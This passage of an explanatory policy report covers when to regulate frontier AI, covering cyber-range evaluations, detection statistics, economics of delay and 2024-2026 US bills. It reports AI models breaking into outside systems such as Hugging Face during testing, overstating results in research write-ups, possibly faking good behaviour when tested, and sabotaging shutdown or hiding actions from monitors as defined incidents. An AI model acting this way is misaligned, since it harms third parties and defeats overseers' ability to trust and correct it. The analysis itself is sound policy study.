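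AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

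This forecast is stronger evidence than those of 2018 because it came from specialists in the field. They had built the test and spent years measuring exactly this ability, and they were still wrong within months.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to the result. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use, and an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But AISI thinks the models could do more with better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them.

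Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "elite" category. A legislator could take this remaining limit as proof that defenders are still ahead, or as the next one that AI will pass. After Zero Energy, nobody should be confident for long that defenders are ahead.

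AISI asked the models to break in, so its test measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. Their inclination has to be judged from the incidents. The main model behind the Hugging Face breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy. A newer model that misbehaved in the same way could probably do more damage. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's own security evaluations is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a test may fake good behavior, which it cannot do with a successful break-in.

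### AI that does AI research

Brooks thought self-improvement was far off because AI could not understand code. That obstacle is mostly gone. The main uncertainty now is whether AI has the judgment to run research, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The researchers compared it with the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

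*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious fault in a laboratory that relied on AI reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

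The findings are compatible because choosing good experiments on a set problem is a different skill from finding a new idea, and because Epoch AI's clean comparison used older models than Opus 5.5. A company could speed up its research a great deal with AI that was only good at choosing experiments. That would shorten the time legislators have to act, even if people still supplied the best ideas.

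The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

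The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is narrow evidence for such a large change. But it gives a date, so legislators will not have to wait long to find out whether it is right. If it is, what Rutschman described as "decades" away will have arrived in about ten years. Otherwise, the forecast will have failed, as the promises about self-driving cars did.

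### When finding nothing is evidence

People who want to wait to regulate often point out that nobody has found a particular danger in existing AI. That is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how likely researchers were to find the danger if it existed.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 untested models have a hidden hazard, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 30% of hazardous models, they will find 30 and pass the other 70, along with all 900 safe models. A model that passed then has a 7.2% chance of being hazardous (70 out of 970), only a little lower than the 10% chance before testing. If the tests catch 95% of hazardous models, only five pass, and the chance falls to about 0.6% (5 out of 905).

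In general, if *p* is the initial chance of a hazard and *d* is the chance that the tests would detect it, finding nothing changes the estimate to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

More testing helps only if the new tests can catch what the old ones missed. If five independent tests that each catch 30% of hazards found nothing, the 10% estimate would fall to about 1.8%, but it would fall only to 7.2% if all five missed the same hazards. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly its models could behave, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so repeating the same audits would not have revealed the behavior either.

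A lack of reported harm can mislead in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on July 21 the head of Hugging Face called the breach "possibly the first of its kind". But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic did not find that case until August because its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had left some out. Likewise, the 2024 claim that there was little evidence of mass harm from AI was reassuring only to the extent that the search for such evidence was thorough.

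Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence, because finding the known cases gives some idea of how well the search works. But with only four known cases, a search that caught half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Regulators could estimate detection rates more reliably by hiding known faults in models and counting how many the testers find. A developer that reports finding no faults should also have to report its tests' detection rate.

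Even a perfect test shows only what the tested models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy accurately showed that model's limits, but lawmakers could not rely on them to predict the limits of the model that OpenAI released in September. A present limit can justify a longer delay in legislating if there is a known reason for it to last, such as the mechanical problems that still hold back robot hands. If the missing ability depends only on software, the limit may justify waiting only until the next model is released.

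## What it costs to act too early or too late

Lawmakers who misjudge how long a limit on AI will last can pass a law too early, which burdens developers and delays useful products, or too late, which leaves people exposed to harm. How bad each mistake is depends largely on whether anyone can undo it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that governments struggle to control a new technology at every stage. At first nobody knows enough about its effects to write good rules. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist changing it. For example, governments began to limit exhaust fumes from cars only after people had bought millions of polluting ones.

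People often cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) criticizes several people who do this, including a writer who wanted governments to regulate AI "early and often". The criticism is fair, because the dilemma also implies that regulators know the least when they act early.

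*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, looks back over 40 years and concludes that the dilemma of acting too early or too late is real but often manageable. Even when an engine is new, chemists already know what its fumes do. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyze, yet regulators have kept both remarkably safe, partly because a small number of competent organizations run them and engineers can add several layers of protection. The article finds risks hardest to manage when they cause harm in a newly discovered way, depend heavily on how people respond, or come from a broad and poorly defined capability.

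AGI fits the last description almost perfectly. But frontier AI has an advantage that nuclear power had, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and they do so in data centers that inspectors can find. That advantage ends when a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The dilemma is therefore worse for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own computers.

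### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1974, when two papers showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road through the forests around Paris. A government that waits can still build the road later, but building it destroys old forest that cannot be restored. If people may later learn more about what the forest is worth, a planner who compares only today's average estimates will build too often, even if that planner does not mind taking risks.

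This argument favors whichever choice is easier to reverse, though it is often used to support delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, applied it to polluted lakes, where doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. If sewage drives out a lake's trout, another species may take their place, and the trout may never return even after the water is clean. A government that controls the pollution and later finds that the lake was safe can allow the pollution again.

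Laws can be hard to reverse too. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, points out that companies cannot recover what they have spent on compliance and that politics makes rules hard to repeal. He notes that this often matters more than the irreversibility of environmental damage. With AI, which of the two risks matters more depends on the measure. A testing requirement that expires after three years is easy to undo, but a ban that breaks up research teams or gives another country the lead is hard to undo, as is the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

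### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of AI risk. Suppose a law would cost 10, and the hazard it addresses has a 5% chance of being real. If the hazard is real, it would cause a loss of 1,000, and the law would prevent 40% of that loss, or 400.

A legislature that acts now loses 10 for certain and has a 5% chance of saving 400. On average, acting is worth 0.05 × 400 − 10 = 10.

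The legislature could instead wait until researchers find out whether the hazard is real, and pass the law only if it is. That avoids paying for an unnecessary law 95% of the time. But a real hazard may strike before anyone has confirmed it, and then the law saves nothing. If *q* is the chance that a real hazard strikes first, waiting is worth

0.05 × (1 − q) × (400 − 10) = 19.5 × (1 − q)

If a real hazard would strike first one time in four, waiting is worth 14.6, which is better than acting now. If it would strike first three times in four, waiting is worth only 4.9, and the legislature should act now. Waiting and acting now are equally good when this probability, *q*, is about 49%.

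Only *q* changed between those two answers. Two legislators could agree on how likely and how bad the hazard is, and on what the law costs and achieves, but vote differently because one expects a clear warning and the other expects the disaster to be the first clear evidence.

The other numbers affect how much risk of being too late a legislature should accept. If *c* is the cost of the law, *p* the chance that the hazard is real and *B* the loss that the law would prevent, the break-even value of *q* is

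c(1 − p) / (p(B − c))

The numerator is what the legislature can expect to waste by acting early, and the denominator is what it can expect to lose by waiting if the hazard always occurs before it acts. The table shows the result of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 49% |
| The hazard has a 3% chance of being real | 2 | 83% |
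| The hazard has a 10% chance of being real | 30 | 23% |
| The law costs 2 | 18 | 10% |
| A real hazard would cost 10,000 | 190 | 5% |
| Repeal recovers 8 of the 10 if the hazard is not real | 17.6 | 10% |

With the original cost and benefit, acting now loses money on average if the hazard has less than a 2.5% chance of being real. People who think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe will reasonably object that this calculation requires an estimate. The last row suggests that making a law easy to repeal partly avoids this problem. Such a law wastes little if the hazard turns out not to exist, so its supporters need less confidence in any estimate.

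The example makes waiting look better than it is in two ways. It assumes that the legislature acts as soon as it learns the truth, whereas real legislatures often take years. It also assumes that the truth will emerge without a law, though the companies with the best evidence may keep it secret. But the example also assumes that an early law works as well as a later one, and legislators who wait may write a better law. Climate policy involves the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and a risk of suddenly crossing a tipping point favor early action.

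### Whether people learn by using AI or by waiting

How researchers learn about a hazard also matters. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a regulator who discovers AI's harms only when people use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5 in each. The regulator gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. If nobody could learn anything, the regulator should allow AI only if the chance that it is harmful was below 20%.

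If using AI reveals whether it is harmful, and people can stop using it, then trying it is worth 1 − 5µ + 0.9(1 − µ), where µ is the probability that it is harmful. That is positive as long as µ is below about 32%, so the chance to learn justifies taking a bigger risk. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error in its formula for this threshold, but his proof gives the 32% figure.) If people cannot stop, the regulator should allow full use immediately only if µ is below about 12%. Above that, it should allow use only on a smaller scale at first, or not at all.

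Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting such technologies gradually. They assume that society learns about the risks over time, however much people use the technology, while Gans assumes that society learns about them through use. Neither assumption fits AI perfectly. After the public had begun using its Bing chatbot, Microsoft learned how it could threaten people, which supports Gans, but researchers can discover other dangers in a laboratory before release.

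In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which a regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must first be tested in a sandbox. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This makes sense for a medical chatbot but is less reassuring for models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face during testing, because the test can cause the harm it is meant to reveal.

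Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned privately or how strongly it is tempted to take risks. They do not settle where to set the cap or how to enforce it, which are the hard parts for AI.

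Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm resulting. They wrote this in early June 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. The breach makes their argument less reassuring about the future, but it did too little damage to show that a pause in 2023 would have been wise.

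Delay can also help by giving safety researchers more time, if their work succeeds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In this scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Even with all of a company's computing power, researchers would need about 17 months to make it safe enough. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

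Under one policy in the model, the company does only safety research at first and then follows its original development path. Its computing power keeps growing, so if it starts that path a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computers for it instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. A version of this policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan takes many of his assumptions from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. His more useful conclusion is that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, which matters a great deal to anyone proposing a pause.

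### What happened with earlier technologies

Governments have acted too late many times. Tobacco and oil companies told the public that the science was unsettled when they had good evidence that their products did harm. Critics of regulation later listed the dangers of both products as false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, found lung cancer from second-hand smoke and global warming among 88 alleged cases of needless regulation.

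Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They found four false alarms: a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, limits on irradiating food, extra corn planting against a crop disease, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu. They classified 28 of the other cases as real risks and 32 as unresolved. No government had acted in another 11, and the remaining 13 involved either a danger that critics had defined too narrowly or a remedy with risks of its own.

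The Scientific Alliance criticized this method in an essay published by Cambridge Network. It said that the definition was too narrow, that the judgments about scientific confidence were subjective, and that the review left mobile phones and genetically modified crops unresolved. It also said the review treated the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as an open question. This last complaint is wrong, because Hansen and Tickner reported that large studies had found no link and classified the case as an alarm on which no government had acted.

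The criticism of the unresolved cases is stronger, because if all 32 turned out to be false alarms on which governments had acted, the total would rise from four to 36. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their count shows that critics often label warnings false alarms too soon, but Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

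The swine flu campaign shows how an early decision can be reasonable and still go badly. In January 1976, a new flu virus infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. By comparison, the flu of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion.

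One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, an approach similar to a trigger law. Other officials feared that people would fall ill and die before the vaccine reached them, or in effect that *q* was high. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses when the outbreak came.

The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. The campaign also left the United States with a national system for tracking disease. In hindsight, stockpiling the vaccine would have been better, but this does not show that it was the better choice in March 1976.

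Food irradiation is a clearer case of excessive caution. After worrying animal studies in the 1960s, US regulators approved no new uses for almost 20 years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would probably be more than twice its costs. But producers could make food safer with better hygiene, which limited the harm from the delay. Delaying AI would similarly do the least harm where people have another way to do the job.

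Nuclear power is more disputed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from US coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, whereas the Chernobyl disaster may eventually kill about 4,000. If safety rules kept the United States burning coal, they may have caused many more deaths than they prevented. Hansen and Tickner reply that new reactors stopped more because of money than because of fear. Utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned plants by September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

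The best-known success for light regulation is the internet. According to an article from the Cato Institute, which favors free markets, light rules help explain why seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms. That may be partly right, but the article also gives much of the credit to immigrant talent, and we can't know what would have happened under stricter rules. The internet's early designers also left security problems that still cost money to fix.

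### Why lists of cases mislead

The figure of four out of 88 doesn't show how often cautious laws turn out to be unnecessary, because Hansen and Tickner collected accusations of needless caution rather than sampling all cautious laws. Most of the accusations came from a few authors who had written against overregulation. The agency's first report, in 2001, had the opposite bias because it included only cases in which governments acted too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless caution but received none they thought suitable.

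Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. Asbestos has identifiable victims, but if a government bans a harmless product, researchers may never collect the evidence to prove it harmless, and the people who would have benefited do not know what they missed. Successful early action can look unnecessary too, because the harm never appears. A 2013 presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 against ozone-destroying chemicals avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, but the people spared cannot be identified.

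The record is also biased when it comes to extinction, because nobody would be left to list a case in which waiting killed everyone. The absence of such cases is therefore not reassuring, but it also doesn't show that any particular warning is right.

### What AI rules cost

Evidence about the cost of AI laws is weaker than either side implies. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The Commission was forecasting the cost of its own proposal, before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. The estimate covered products such as software for screening job applicants, so it is a poor guide to what a developer of frontier models would pay.

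There is better evidence that the prospect of liability can discourage invention. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, though fewer patents do not necessarily mean that patients were worse off. This result is a problem for people who would leave AI to the courts, because the threat of lawsuits, not a licensing agency, discouraged the inventors.

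Regulation has delayed some AI products. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe when Ireland's regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. It released a limited version the following March. These delays came from privacy law, and the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came from export controls, so a country can delay AI products even without an AI statute.

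The Cato Institute's article warns that regulation would set the United States back in its competition with China and burden start-ups more than large companies. It offers arguments for both claims but no measurements. Its estimates of how much AI might add to US output over ten years range from 1% to 15%, which is too wide to estimate the cost of delay. Carvao (2025), in *The Dual Imperative*, argues that a lack of regulation also harms society, and that rules can encourage companies to develop safer technology.

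Competition with China is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak one to registration or short tests. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those estimates, a two-year pause by one country would give away the lead, while a month of testing before release would use up a modest part of it, and less if developers kept working on the next model. China itself already required developers to register frontier systems in February 2025, when the United States did not.

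## What the bills of 2024 to 2026 require

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires companies to register or test their most capable AI models. The first serious attempt at such a law was in California, where legislators debated in 2024 how much evidence of danger they needed before passing one.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them modified at great expense. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the power grid. If it could, they would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They would also have needed to be able to shut down any copies in their possession, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

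The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, described much harsher requirements. It said developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it, and could be liable if a third party bypassed its restrictions. Companies that rented out computing power had to predict how their customers intended to use it. The bill also contained criminal penalties and a new state regulator, but legislators removed both later in August. The objection to judging a model's safety before training was fair, because developers cannot test a model they have not yet trained.

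On August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She thought the science of AI safety was in its infancy. The bill referred companies to guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and she objected that this guidance did not yet exist. She also thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as discrimination and deepfakes. On August 15, California members of the House sent their own letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Congressional opponents of the bill also claimed that month that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

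In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren on August 11 that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible" risks, not extinction. Bloomberg had reported that national security experts found AI models rapidly approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both named such weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Wiener pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft of its guidance in July, and he argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards.

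Wiener answered the criticism about neglecting present harms by listing nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election disinformation and automated decisions. California had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills. This is good evidence that worry about future AI does not crowd out work on present harm, at least in a legislature that considers its bills one at a time.

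Wiener's evidence on weapons was weak by scientific standards because it relied partly on newspaper accounts of tests that outsiders could not examine. But he wanted to require testing, which takes less evidence to justify than a ban. Lofgren had a stronger case on standards. If experts have not agreed on what counts as a reasonable precaution, a company learns whether it took one only when a court decides, after the harm has occurred. Wiener's concern about cyberattacks now has more support, because frontier models can carry them out against hardened test networks.

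Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size rather than by how people used them, and warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law with a better empirical basis. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), writing that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should handle the matter.

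Newsom's point about small models is a better reason to add a test of models' abilities to the law than to exempt the largest models, which were the most likely to gain dangerous abilities first.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto and a few months after the *California Report*. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees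 who warn of catastrophic danger.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 focuses on the largest developers and on catastrophe, requires written safety plans and protects whistleblowers. It dropped the duties to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, along with the outside audits and the checks on people who rent computing power. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, though outsiders would at least be able to read and criticize the framework.

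Other states have copied the idea and extended it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes New York's law as similar to California's and says the main difference in Illinois's bill, SB 315, is that it requires independent audits. In California, Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

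### Congress and the president in 2026

After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed or revived several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* surveys them as of mid-September. The four covered here differ mainly in what they assume about AI. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were still drafting a fifth, which revises a 2023 bill and would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harm their models do.

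President Trump opposes most of this. On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is fair, but the leaders' motives, whatever they are, are not evidence that the danger is invented.

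Eight days later Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, apparently unaware that the term already had a meaning. If officials comply, federal documents will use almost the same term for ordinary AI, such as spam filters, and for the technology Senator Sanders wants to ban. Trump does accept some oversight, however. In June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

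Congress has moved slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, as the House was about to leave until after the November elections. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to move faster. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

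Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the bill that assumes the least about future AI. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported it on September 3. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on September 9, but WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced the following week.

The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes a bill meant to address AI agents that organizations don't know they have. An employee may start an agent, or a supplier may build one into its software. Under the bill, NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, watching for agents that exceed their limits, and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how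 they buy and use agents, while the standards would be guidance for everyone else.

An inventory would help even if AI never improved again. It might have helped OpenAI notice sooner what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach. But an inventory covers only the organization's own network, and the bill would not limit what a developer may train or test.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, a network company whose business is the internet's domain name system, welcomed standards based on that system. The standards could still be good, but NIST would need to check that they don't simply describe one supplier's product.

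### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It covers any AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users, or shut it down entirely. It would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

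Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

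After determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

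Lieu defends the bill by saying that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". This is a strong argument for planning a shutdown in advance, because hospitals and banks may depend on the system by the time an emergency occurs. The bill would have officials consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

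The bill's text is narrower than its sponsors' description. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text lets the Secretary give an order only after an incident has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident need not hurt anyone, so this limit matters less than it might seem. For example, a model hiding what it was doing from its monitors would count as an incident.

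The exception for testing is a bigger problem. None of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for simulations, where researchers may deliberately tempt a model to resist shutdown, but the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that a model is no longer being tested once it escapes. A company could reply that "other structured testing" need not happen in a controlled environment. The text dates from July 13, eight days before the Hugging Face breach became public, which may explain why it leaves the question open. Congress could settle the question by adding that the exception ends when a system affects computers outside the test.

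The revenue test creates a second gap. If a company kept its most powerful model for its own research, the bill might not cover that model, because the company would earn nothing from offering it to others. A shutdown duty also does little about open-weight models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the four bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other sponsors. In September, LegiScan listed it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

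Its duties increase with the size of the developer. Revenue and spending count over the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
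| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. It does not count information that people could find in a similar form outside an AI model. Congress would in effect write marginal risk into law, as many opponents of early regulation have asked.

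The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

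Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene before an incident and inside a company's own laboratory. It also makes loss of control a reportable incident, with no general exception for tests. Under the bill, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably have led to a report. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending risk of harm on a far larger scale.

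The time limits also make the power easy to reverse if officials misjudge the danger. The bill would make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer give that risk as their reason for using export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, though they might still act for a different reason.

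Its central standard is harder to apply. The outside assessors must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. A hypothetical model might bring $50 billion in benefits but carry some chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If that chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction differed from the typical forecaster's by a factor of about eight, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite verdicts.

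The bill partly makes up for this by regulating the assessors. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them only if they were independent of the AI industry and had a sound plan for measuring risk. An assessor could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Although this encourages assessors to be strict, they would also have a reason to be lenient, because each developer would choose and retain its own. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the assessors were still independent.

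King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to these assessors and can therefore adapt as AI changes. He is right about the standards, but the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, only Congress could bring that company under the law. A company that spent billions on research but had little revenue would also avoid the audits, however powerful its models were.

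Industry has different complaints. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June, the trade group NetChoice warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but the assessors still see everything.

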